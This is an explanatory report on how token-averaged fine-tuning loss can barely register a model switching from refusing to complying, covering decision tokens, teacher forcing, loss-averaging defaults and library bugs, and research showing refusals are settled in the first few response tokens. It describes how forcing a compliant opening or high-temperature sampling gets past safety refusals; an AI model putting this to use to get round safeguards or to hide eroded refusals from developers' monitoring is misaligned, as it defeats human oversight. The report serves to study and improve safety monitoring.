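# Why token-averaged fine-tuning loss barely registers refuse-or-comply decisions

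## How is the fine-tuning loss computed, and what is a decision token?

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a language model that can already continue text to answer requests, by training it to imitate the responses developers want to a collection of prompts. During training, developers usually monitor the loss, which averages the model's prediction error over every token of those responses. Whether the model refuses a request, hedges (answers only in part, or with heavy qualification) or complies may depend on very few of those tokens, so the average could barely change even if the behaviour reverses. How far this is true depends on how the loss is computed and what counts as a decision token.

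### From tokens to a loss

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the model picks a token, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them.

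When responses are sampled, a model may refuse a prompt in some samples and not in others. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to prompts that seven models had refused under greedy decoding. They used temperature 2.0, where 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals, but for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one sample in ten was a coherent response that did not refuse. A refusal rate (the share of sampled responses to a fixed set of prompts that a judge labels refusals) therefore means little without the decoding settings. The same is true of the harmfulness rate (the share of sampled responses to harmful prompts that a judge labels harmful), which papers often call attack success rate.

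Each training example consists of a prompt x and a reference response y, the text against which the loss is computed. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of the whole response is a sum over its T tokens:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position t. Change the sign, divide by the number of tokens, and the result is the token-averaged loss:

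$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A reference token has a loss of 0.11 nats if the model gave it probability 0.9, 0.69 nats if the probability was 0.5, and 4.61 nats if it was 0.01. Some developers prefer to report perplexity, $e^{L}$. A loss of 0.69 nats is a perplexity of 2, as if the model had guessed evenly between two tokens at every position.

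The sum leaves out the prompt. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes this masking as a factor on each token's loss, 1 for response tokens and 0 for everything else. Masking the prompt is a convention, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) makes it adjustable by giving prompt tokens and response tokens separate factors. Setting these to 0 and 1 gives the usual loss. More generally, multiplying each token's loss by its own factor before summing is called token weighting. The factors within a response can differ mathematically.

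Validation loss is the same calculation on examples that the developers hold out of training. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation defines the loss that this widely used tool logs, in both training and evaluation, as the average cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the reference token) over all non-masked tokens in the logging interval. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) instead divides each example's loss by its own length, then averages over examples. The difference matters for refusals because they tend to be short. If a 20-token refusal is averaged with a 400-token answer, the refusal has under 5% of the weight in the pooled average but half in the two-stage average.

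The loss is computed with teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token with the reference's earlier tokens as context, even if it would have generated different ones. Suppose the reference response refuses, but the model would have complied if it had generated its own response. The loss still scores the later words of the refusal given the earlier ones, and a model that would never have started a refusal may predict those later words quite well.

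Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare two models directly, without a reference token. For each possible next token, it takes the log of the first model's probability divided by the second's, then averages these logs, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the first model gives 0.9 to "I" and 0.1 to "Here", and the second gives 0.1 to "I" and 0.9 to "Here", the KL divergence at that position is about 1.76 nats.

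### One request, two responses

The request "How do I open a padlock without the key?" is borderline because it might come from the owner of a garden shed or from a thief. A dataset could pair it with either of these reference responses.

- Refusing: "I can't help you open a padlock without its key. A locksmith can check that the lock is yours and cut it off."
- Complying: "Here is the usual method. Cut a thin strip from a drinks can, fold it into a shim and slide it down beside the shackle."

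Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse the request or comply with it. The table shows, token by token, the probability that its finished response will be a refusal. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Reference response | Token | Refusal probability before | Refusal probability after | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "I" | 0.50 | 0.55 | settles little |
| Refusing | "can" | 0.55 | 0.52 | settles little |
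| Refusing | "'t" | 0.52 | 0.98 | decision token |
| Refusing | "help you open a padlock…" | 0.98 | 0.98 or above | content tokens |
| Complying | "Here" | 0.50 | 0.02 | decision token |
| Complying | "is the usual method…" | 0.02 | 0.02 or below | content tokens |

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) lists the token numbers for "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and they show that the phrase is split into three tokens. The versions with a straight and a curly apostrophe share their first two tokens and differ in the third. "I can't help" and "I can show you" therefore both start with the tokens for "I can", and in this example the next token determines whether the response is a refusal.

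All tokens after that fragment are content tokens, which carry out a decision already made. They may be hard to predict, such as the mention of a locksmith or a drinks can, but they don't affect whether the response refuses. The opening of a response is its first few tokens, such as "I can't" or "Here is", and can include tokens that are not decision tokens.

### The definition by effect

A decision token is a token whose choice strongly changes the probability that the whole response refuses, hedges or complies. We can measure the change by having the model complete the response many times from just before the token and many times from just after it, then comparing how often it refuses.

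The method comes from work on mathematics, where it tracks correct answers instead of refusals. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) illustrates it on one problem by drawing 529 completions after each token of a GPT-4o solution. The report calls a token "pivotal" if it changes the probability of success by 0.2 or more. Such points seem to be rare. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that, with enough resampling, the distribution of outcomes is smooth at almost every position and jumps at only a few. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the method to refusals, but it resamples after each sentence instead of each token and draws ten completions each time.

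The completions have to be sampled because, as *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out, a greedy completion from any point in a greedy response reproduces the rest of that response. With greedy completions, every refusal would appear settled before its first token, regardless of the probabilities.

Sampling noise can be mistaken for a decision. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for tokens at which a mathematical solution goes wrong. It samples 64 completions per position and requires the success rate to fall by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, so a measured fall from 0.60 to 0.40 does not count, but one from 0.65 to 0.35 does. The procedure took 4,047 hours of computing time on A100 GPUs for 1,610 pairs of model and problem, which largely explains why people who study refusals use methods that need less compute.

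The before-and-after comparison can also miss a token that determines the response if the model was already very likely to choose it. By the chain rule, the refusal probability before a token is the average of the refusal probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how probable each token is. If the chosen token had probability q, generating it can change the refusal probability by at most 1 − q. So if a model opens with "I can't" 99 times in 100, the refusal probability barely changes when those words appear, even though a different opening would have led to a different response.

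Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, solve this problem by replacing the token with an alternative and comparing the outcomes that follow. In their example, a model is asked for the British head of state. If it writes that the current year is 2021, it goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it names King Charles. They tested only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, so for a model that is nearly certain to refuse, an experimenter would have to force the other opening by hand. The definition above refers to a token's choice so that it covers both comparisons. We can compare outcomes before and after the token when the model is uncertain, and outcomes under different tokens when it is not.

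### Three substitutes that can disagree with it

The simplest proxy for a decision token is the first token of the response, which works tolerably well for some models. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests, while on harmless ones the leading token, "Here", averages only 0.26. But "I" also begins "I can show you", so Howard and colleagues' refusal detector treats a lone "I" as compatible with a refusal and checks the tokens that follow. Other refusals start with the topic. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "Embezzling is a felony, I can't help you", whose first token could just as easily begin an explanation of accounting fraud. A strong preference for one first token also doesn't show that the choice has much effect on the outcome. On grade-school mathematics, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token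 Exploration* (2026) finds that the share of correct answers stays nearly flat across a model's twenty most likely first tokens, although their probabilities fall steeply. That result concerns correctness and may not carry over to refusal.

The token with the largest loss is the one to which the model gave the lowest probability, but it may not be the decision token. In the padlock example, "shim" might have a probability of 0.02 and a loss of 3.9 nats, while "Here", the decision token, might have a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.1 nats. In a real solution from the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, the word "negative" had a probability of 0.31 and made success more likely, while many far less probable tokens made little difference.

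Ko and colleagues report that, depending on the model, 38% to 82% of their cliff tokens were the model's own first choice. That count includes tokens with a probability above 0.99, which by the chain-rule limit cannot lower the chance of success by more than 0.01, so they more likely reflect noise in the 64-completion estimates. With those tokens excluded, a safer figure is that 25% to 42% of cliff tokens were first choices at positions where the model was noticeably uncertain. Even this lower range shows that a token can decide the outcome without being surprising.

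The remaining shortcut is to identify decision tokens with a list of words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Bach and Tran choose "I", "cannot" and "can't" from common refusal templates and keep the fine-tuned model's logits for those words close to the original model's at every position. This may be a sensible way to protect refusals, but a word list does not show where the model decides to refuse or comply. "Sorry to hear you're locked out" can introduce full instructions, and a "cannot" halfway through a refusal does not change the decision.

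The refusal-opening probability is the total probability that a model gives to a stated set of openings that begin refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) computes this kind of total by multiplying the next-token probabilities within each string and adding up the results. The measurement is useful, but it depends on which openings are in the set. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, "I can't" accounts for about 88% of the refusals in an evaluation set of 11,000 prompts. The log-probability of "I can't" separates refused prompts from answered ones with an AUROC of 0.764, so a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

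### The loss as a number and the loss as a source of gradients

The token-averaged loss has two uses that are easy to confuse. Developers monitor its value, and a fall from 1.10 to 1.08 nats looks like a small improvement whichever tokens caused it. The training algorithm needs only the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. It uses the gradient to move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

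*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient with respect to the logits. At each position, this is the model's predicted distribution minus a vector with a 1 at the reference token and 0 elsewhere, so the reference token's entry is its probability minus 1. When the complying response is the reference, the decision token "Here", with probability 0.12, gets an entry of −0.88, and a content token with probability 0.98 gets −0.02. Dividing by T shrinks both entries by the same factor, so the decision token's entry is still 44 times the content token's in size. However, a long response has many content tokens whose gradients may add up, and the gradients from all tokens act on the same parameters.

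This report examines the claim that the token-averaged loss hardly changes when a model switches from refusing to complying, or the reverse, because the decision occupies so few of the token positions being averaged. The claim is about monitoring the loss value. Even if it is true, training on that loss can still cause the switch through its gradients.

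## How much can a reversed refusal move the averaged loss?

A reversed decision has a fixed cost in nats, which the token-averaged loss divides by the length of the response. If the decision token's probability falls from p to q and the model predicts every other token as well as before, the average over T response tokens rises by

$$\Delta L=\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose a reference refusal is 300 tokens long, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of its decision token from 0.95 to 0.05. If that token alone determines whether the model refuses, the refusal rate on the prompt falls from about 95% to about 5%. The loss at the decision token rises by 2.94 nats, from 0.05 to 3.00, but the average over the response rises by only 0.0098. A response loss of 1.000 would become 1.010, a change few developers would investigate.

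A reversal increases the total loss by the same amount whether it happens at one token or is spread over several. By the chain rule, the losses of the tokens in an opening add up to the negative log-probability of the whole opening. If the probability of "I can't" falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the total loss over its three tokens rises by 2.94 nats.

Fine-tuning also changes the model's predictions for the 299 content tokens in this example. Suppose the loss on each falls by 0.05 nats, as when a token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.526. These reductions add up to 14.95 nats. Even after adding the increase from the reversed decision, the total loss falls by 12.0 nats and the average by 0.040. A reduction of 0.01 nats per content token would have been enough to cancel that increase.

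This matters most when software uses the averaged loss to make decisions. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* describes a setting that keeps only the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best score on a chosen metric, and its example uses evaluation perplexity. If the loss in the illustration started at 1.00 nats, perplexity would fall from 2.72 to 2.61, so the training run would keep the checkpoint that complies and discard the one that refuses.

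When the reference response complies, the change in loss has the opposite sign. Raising the decision token's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 lowers the average loss over 300 tokens by 0.0098 nats, which is indistinguishable on a loss curve from slightly better learning.

### Why the later tokens don't give it away

Even if a model would comply and write a completely different response, the other 299 tokens need not become much harder to predict, because teacher forcing conditions each prediction on the preceding reference tokens.

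Suppose the fine-tuned model now answers the padlock request with instructions 95 times in 100. To score it on the refusing reference, the training library supplies "I can" as context and records a high loss for the fragment that turns "can" into "can't". It then supplies "I can't" and records a low loss for "help", which almost any English-language model would predict there. The word "key" is just as easy to predict after "open a padlock without its". The refusal produces a high loss only at the fragment where the model would have done something else, because the context for every later token already contains the refusal.

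Fine-tuning can thus make the reference's opening much less probable and leave the probability of the rest, given that opening, unchanged.

Real fine-tuning may also change the loss on the rest of the refusal, since all positions share the same parameters. A model that has learned to comply might become worse at continuing refusals. If each of the 299 content tokens in the illustrative refusal became 0.05 nats harder to predict, the average would rise by 0.060 nats in total, and a developer might well notice. But five-sixths of that rise would come from the content tokens, so its size would be poor evidence of a changed decision, because a model could become worse at continuing refusals and still begin them every time.

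Changing the loss formula does not remove the problem by itself. Li and colleagues rewrite the fine-tuning loss in terms of reinforcement learning, treating each next token as an action, but they point out that the contexts are still teacher-forced. Giving the decision token more weight would increase its share of the loss, but the later tokens would still follow the reference's opening rather than the model's own.

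### Two averages of the same losses

The result also depends on whether the library averages the loss over all tokens in the validation set at once or within each response first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the code for both.

An example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how a single high-loss token affects the average. Two responses, one of five tokens and one of ten, each have a loss of 10 at one token and 1 at every other. The average loss is 2.8 for the short response and 1.9 for the long one. Averaging these two values gives 2.35, while pooling all fifteen tokens gives 2.2. The high-loss token contributes 2 to the short response's average but only 1 to the long one's.

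The gap widens when refusals and answers differ more in length. For example, a validation set might contain 100 refusals of 20 tokens each and 900 answers of 400 tokens each, with the probability of the decision token in every refusal falling from 0.95 to 0.05 and nothing else changing. These figures, like those in the table, are illustrative.

| | All tokens pooled | Each response averaged first |
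|---|---|---|
| Weight of the refusals in the average | 0.55% | 10% |
| Increase when every refusal reverses (nats) | 0.0008 | 0.0147 |
| Improvement per answer token that would cancel it (nats) | 0.0008 | 0.0164 |

The second convention multiplies the increase by 18, because the mean response in the set has 362 tokens and the refusals have 20. Even so, 0.0147 nats is a small change for a model that now complies with nearly every request it should refuse. With pooling, the change would appear in the fourth decimal place.

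The reversal is hard to detect in the averaged loss when the refusals are long or when they are mixed with many longer responses. If the set contained only the 100 refusals, the same reversal would add 0.147 nats under either convention, which would be easy to notice.

### What training libraries compute

Most developers never choose between these averages, because the library has a default. Fireworks AI, which offers model training as a service, divides accumulated gradients by the number of tokens with a loss by default. According to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of fine-tuning datasets, the Open-Instruct framework from the Allen Institute for AI adds up the token losses without dividing them. A sum gives all tokens equal weight, as pooling does. If the average loss were 1 nat per token in the illustrative validation set, the reversed refusals would add 294 nats to a total of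 362,000.

Some developers use both conventions in turn. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a language model, describes fine-tuning in two stages. The first averages the loss over all output tokens in the batch. The second averages it within each conversation and then across conversations, so that long outputs dominate less. A 20-token refusal would have far more influence on the loss in the second stage, and a jump in the loss curve between the stages would not mean that the model had changed.

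The loss a library computes has also differed from its stated loss, mostly because of gradient accumulation. When a batch is too large for a graphics card's memory, the library splits it into mini-batches, computes the gradients for each and adds them up before updating the parameters. The result should match that of the undivided batch, but for years it often didn't. Libraries averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages, so a mini-batch with few response tokens counted as much as one with many.

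*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) traced the discrepancy to the division by token count. Daniel and Michael, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, kept 16 examples per update and varied the number of mini-batches they split them into. More splitting always gave a higher training loss. When they removed the division, the loss curves coincided. They credit Benjamin Marie with the report that prompted their work and a researcher named Zhaofeng with the original discovery in 2021.

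They also give a proof, for two mini-batches of two sequences, that the faulty loss is always higher when lengths differ. The proof replaces each sequence's summed loss with the same average value, which gives short sequences a higher loss per token. If a dataset's short sequences are refusals that the model predicts easily, the same error would lower the reported loss.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* followed a day later, on October 16, 2024. The corrected code adds up the losses from all the mini-batches in an update and divides once by the total number of tokens that count toward the loss. Suppose that a 20-token refusal and a 400-token answer are in separate mini-batches, and the probability of the refusal's decision token falls from 0.95 to 0.05. The corrected calculation raises the reported loss by 0.007 nats, compared with 0.074 under the old one, which accidentally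 gave short responses extra weight. The correction is right for anyone who wants a token average, but it makes a reversed refusal harder to see in the loss.

The old behaviour can return when developers write their own loss function. According to *Gradient accumulation* in Hugging Face's current documentation, the function should accept a token count and divide by it. If developers leave the count out, the library divides by the number of mini-batches instead.

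Other libraries took longer to change. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found the error in three widely used open-source frameworks: OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl. Verl's developers fixed it in November 2025, but it remained in the other two when the paper appeared in April 2026. The same distortion arises when several processors each average their own share of a batch. The code came from pretraining, where developers pack text so that every processor gets the same number of tokens and the two averages agree. Fine-tuning responses vary in length, so the averages differ at almost every step.

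Limozin and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. Correcting the averaging alone raised the mean score from 48.3 to 49.1, which is about one standard deviation across the three runs. It also made the loss curve much less erratic. They did not test refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of average changes how often a model refuses.

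Hugging Face also documents its evaluation loss as a token average, but Hsu (2025), in *How to calculate evaluation loss correctly (HF Trainer is not correct!)*, found that the library averaged over the tokens in each evaluation batch and then averaged the batch results. With one response per batch, this gives the per-response average, and as batches grow it moves towards the average over all tokens.

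A post on Hugging Face's user forum, *[Trainer] Evaluation loss changes with batch size*, reports that one model's loss on the same 512 text samples was 2.414 with a batch size of 1 and 2.296 with a batch size of 16. That difference of 0.118 nats is about eight times the effect of reversing every refusal in the illustrative set when each response is averaged first, and 145 times the effect when tokens are pooled. Even going from a batch size of 8 to 16 moved the loss by 0.002 nats, more than twice the pooled effect. The samples were pretraining text, and the difference could be smaller or larger on a fine-tuning set. But a developer comparing two checkpoints should at least use the same batch size, example order and library version.

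### Small probabilities of failure

In the cases so far, the decision reverses almost completely. Safety failures can be much rarer than that, and when they are, the logarithm keeps the change in loss small even before averaging.

When a token's probability p is close to 1, its loss is approximately 1 − p. At the decision token of a refusal, 1 − p is roughly the probability that the model will not refuse. The loss at that token therefore roughly equals the failure rate, and an increase in that rate from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only about 0.009 nats. For a service that receives a million such requests, that increase means 10,000 responses that don't refuse instead of 1,000.

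The table gives the increase for several illustrative changes, again with a 300-token refusal and no change at the other tokens.

| Decision token's probability | Share of responses that don't refuse | Increase at the token (nats) | Increase in the average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 to 0.99 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.009 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 1% to 10% | 0.095 | 0.0003 |
| 0.95 to 0.50 | 5% to 50% | 0.64 | 0.002 |
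| 0.95 to 0.05 | 5% to 95% | 2.94 | 0.0098 |
| 0.95 to 0.0001 | 5% to 99.99% | 9.16 | 0.031 |

The first two rows both show a tenfold increase in failures. The last two describe models that would behave almost identically in a test of 20 samples, but the final one adds three times as much loss because the logarithm grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. A fall from 0.01 to 0.001 would add 2.30 nats, about 250 times the increase from a fall from 0.999 to 0.99, although the probability changes by 0.009 in both cases. The loss is therefore far less sensitive when refusals have just begun to fail than when the model has already stopped refusing.

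The loss also depends on how the failures are distributed. If a model refuses each of 100 prompts with probability 0.999 and fine-tuning lowers every probability to 0.99, the mean loss at the decision token rises by 0.009 nats. If fine-tuning instead lowers the probability to 0.001 on one prompt and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the mean rises by 0.069 nats. The overall refusal rate is about 99% in both cases. A complete reversal on a few prompts is therefore easier to detect at the decision tokens than a slight weakening on all of them, though both would be far too small to see in a pooled average with 900 long answers.

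### Is the change larger than the noise?

A validation loss is an estimate from a limited sample of responses, some of which are much harder to predict than others. Suppose, for illustration, that the average losses of individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats. The mean over 1,000 random responses then has a standard error of 0.4/√1000, or 0.013 nats. Reversing every refusal in the mixed set adds 0.0147 nats if each response is averaged first, which is barely more than one standard error. If the tokens are pooled, it adds 0.0008 nats, about a sixteenth of a standard error. A developer would need about 240,000 responses to make the standard error as small as the pooled increase.

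The training loss is noisier, because each point on the curve may come from a single batch. Daniel and Michael mention 32 as a small batch size for fine-tuning. With the same standard deviation, the loss on such a batch has a standard error of 0.07 nats, roughly five times the larger of the two effects.

These standard errors describe how much the loss would vary if the developer drew new responses each time. But developers usually score successive checkpoints on the same validation set, which allows a paired comparison. They subtract the old loss from the new one for each response and average the differences. A response about an obscure topic may have a high loss under both checkpoints, but the subtraction removes the part they share.

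In the simplest case, where only the 100 decision tokens change, 900 differences are zero and the other 100 are 0.147 nats. Their mean is 0.0147 nats with a standard error of 0.0014, so the effect is now more than ten standard errors from zero and any reasonable test would detect it. Pooling shrinks the effect and the standard error together, which leaves the effect as easy to detect as before.

Fine-tuning also changes the loss on content tokens, however, and this noise does not cancel. Suppose it changes each response's average loss by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. If we average within each response first, the effect of the reversal is still seven standard errors from zero. If we pool all the tokens, it is only about half a standard error from zero, because the random changes in the 400-token answers get much more weight than the refusals. A paired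 comparison can therefore detect the reversal, but only with per-response averaging or a much larger validation set.

A mean increase of 0.0147 nats could come from 100 reversed refusals, from a model that predicts every token in every response slightly worse, or from a new way of wording refusals without changing the decision to refuse. The statistical test cannot distinguish between these causes, and a smaller p-value is only stronger evidence that something changed.

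The test can also miss a large change in behavior. If all 100 refusals in the mixed set reverse while the loss on each of the 900 answers falls by 0.0164 nats per token, the mean paired difference under per-response averaging is zero, and adding more responses in the same proportions does not change it.

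## What shows that refusals are settled in the first few tokens?

The calculations so far assumed that a model settles whether to refuse in the first token or first few tokens of its response. The evidence supports three claims that are easy to confuse: that a response's opening predicts whether it will be a refusal, that the opening causes the rest of the response to refuse, and that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly at the opening. These claims need separate tests. For example, if the prompt alone determined both the opening and everything after it, openings would predict refusals perfectly without causing them.

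### Openings as predictors

The best-known figures come from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harmful use. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

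These figures show that the two models worded their refusals very uniformly. They don't measure how often other responses begin with the same words, so a model that opened every response with "I cannot" would score 100%.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared the first tokens of refusals and other responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They used 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with the answer options removed, and sampled ten responses per question from Llama and eight from Qwen. The first token was "I" in 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other responses. For Qwen, the first token was "I" or "As" (from "As a language model") in 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other responses.

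The chance that a response starting with "I" is a refusal also depends on how common refusals are. Llama refused in 10% of its responses, so about 87% of those starting with "I" were refusals. Qwen refused in only 1.3%, and the figure for responses starting with "I" or "As" falls to about 60%. These numbers may overstate how well the first token predicts a refusal, because Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't". A refusal without such a phrase would count as an answer.

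The smaller Qwen3-1.7B opens nearly all its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". But *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) calls an opener "a propensity, not a guarantee" and reports both the first-token rate and a judge's verdict on the response.

Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, classified chats using the probabilities of all possible first tokens instead of the token the model chose. They compared each chat with its three nearest neighbours in a set of about 3,000. The F1 score for refusals, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.997 or 0.998 for three small open models, 0.995 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.987 for GPT-4o.

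However, they labelled the chats by prompt, so a harmful request counted as a refusal whatever the model would have replied. The classifier may therefore have detected harmful prompts instead of refusals. Two smaller observations suggest that it also detected something about the response. Some harmless requests with missing material, such as an instruction to translate a sentence that wasn't there, fell close to the refusals. So did a request for a cake recipe when the developer's instructions forbade the model to give one.

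For models from 2026, the best evidence comes from Howard and colleagues, whose refusal detector checks each greedy response against a list of known refusal openings. The list missed 2.7% of refusals by Gemma-4-12B and 9.8% by Qwen3.8-27B, but 20.3% by the older Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the missed refusals began by deflecting the request or objecting to it. Only 31 of 8,512 refusals from seven models began by complying and declined later, a median of 22 tokens into the response. The responses stopped at 128 tokens, so the count excludes any that would have declined after that.

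### How long is an opening, and what comes before it?

The words that refuse can come several tokens into a response. In the same paper, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". In the examples Howard and colleagues traced, "sorry" is the third token, and the seventh is "cannot" or the first piece of "can't" or "don't".

Logit lens results do not show which, if any, of these seven tokens is the decision token. The logit lens turns the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token predictions. Howard and colleagues used it and found that in 17 refusals, "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 of 28. They warn that this "does not identify a causal refusal decision point". It shows the layer at which a word becomes the leading candidate at a position in text the model has already written. It does not show what would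 have happened after a different word.

The outcome is also predictable before the response begins. A linear classifier applied to the activations at the last token of the prompt predicts whether the greedy response will refuse, with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996 on all seven models. In most cases, then, the prompt may largely determine the outcome, which first becomes visible in the opening of the response.

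This hardly matters for monitoring the loss, because the loss leaves out the prompt. But it weakens the inference that the apology causes the refusal it predicts, since a harmful prompt could produce both.

### Forcing the opening

To test whether the opening has its own effect, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the prompt and the model the same. Qi and colleagues did this with base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had safety training. They wrote the first words of a refusal and let the model continue. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

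| Words at the start of the response | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, both base models produced harmful content about as rarely as the safety-trained versions do without one (0% of the time for Llama-2 and 2.1% for Gemma). Conversely, a safety-trained model becomes much more likely to produce harmful content once its response begins as if complying.

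This experiment is the strongest evidence that openings have a causal effect, and it shows that the effect builds up over several tokens. When responses open with "I apologize", about one in seven is harmful. Adding "but I cannot" reduces that to one or two in a hundred. The effect cannot be attributed to a single token, because the experiment supplies all the words of each opening at once.

It also measures whether a response is harmful, not whether it is a refusal. If a base model writes "I cannot" and then drifts off topic, the response is harmless but not clearly a refusal. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of these effects may differ in current models.

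Ordinary text prediction probably explains why the first few tokens settle a refusal. People who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they have just refused, and a base model has learned that pattern from its training text. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how well two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, predict a refusal once it has begun. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, and recorded the probability that the base model assigned to each token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at a much higher value.

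Lyu and colleagues' theory assumes that this probability approaches 1. They call their measurement a "soft" analogue of the assumption and argue that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary prose, which can be worded in many ways. Tokens with a probability around 0.5 still add noticeably to the loss.

Still, the result supports the earlier point about teacher forcing and extends it to models without safety training. The probability rose similarly over the course of the harmful responses, which suggests that text of either kind tends to continue as it began.

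### A different opening can still refuse

Howard and colleagues' samples from Qwen2.5-7B show that a model can stop using a particular refusal phrase and still refuse, so the phrase doesn't determine the refusal. They took harmful prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding and sampled 10,190 responses at each of several temperatures. As the temperature rose from 1.0 to 2.0, the share of responses that began with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but the share that were coherent and did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

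In most of the samples that no longer contained the standard phrase, the model still refused in other words, such as "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice". Using the drop in the probability of "I'm sorry" to measure the change in behavior would therefore greatly overstate it. The finding is compatible with Qi and colleagues' experiment, because random sampling mostly replaced one refusal opening with another, whereas a forced opening can lead the model into a response it would rarely give by itself.

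Epifantsev and colleagues changed the start of the response indirectly, by telling the model to reply with only the letter of the correct answer. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B had refused more often than not in open form, this lowered the probability of "I" as the first token from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52, so most of the drop came from the instruction about format. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way.

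This is weaker evidence than the forced opening, though it looks like a modern version of it. The instruction changes the task as well as the first token, and a one-letter answer is too short to include a later refusal. A model might also treat picking option B as less dangerous than explaining a procedure.

### What safety training changes

Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes a model's output distribution mainly over the first few response tokens. They paired the 330 HEx-PHI instructions with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. At each token of those answers, they measured the KL divergence between the predictions of a safety-trained model and its base model. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

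The low values later in the curve mean that the safety-trained model continues a harmful answer much as the base model would. This helps explain why a compliant opening is so effective. But the curve has several limits as evidence about decisions.

From the second token onwards, the comparison covers only how the models continue a harmful answer, so it doesn't show how much they would differ when continuing a refusal.

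KL divergence also includes changes in wording that don't affect the outcome. If the two models in the earlier example differed over "Sorry" and "I" instead of "I" and "Here", the divergence would be just as large, although both might be about to refuse.

The curve averages over responses, so it can hide decisions that come late and at varying positions. If every response had one later token with a divergence of 5 nats, and those tokens were spread evenly over 100 positions, they would raise the curve by only 0.05 nats at each position. A peak at the first token is easy to see partly because averaging doesn't spread it across positions.

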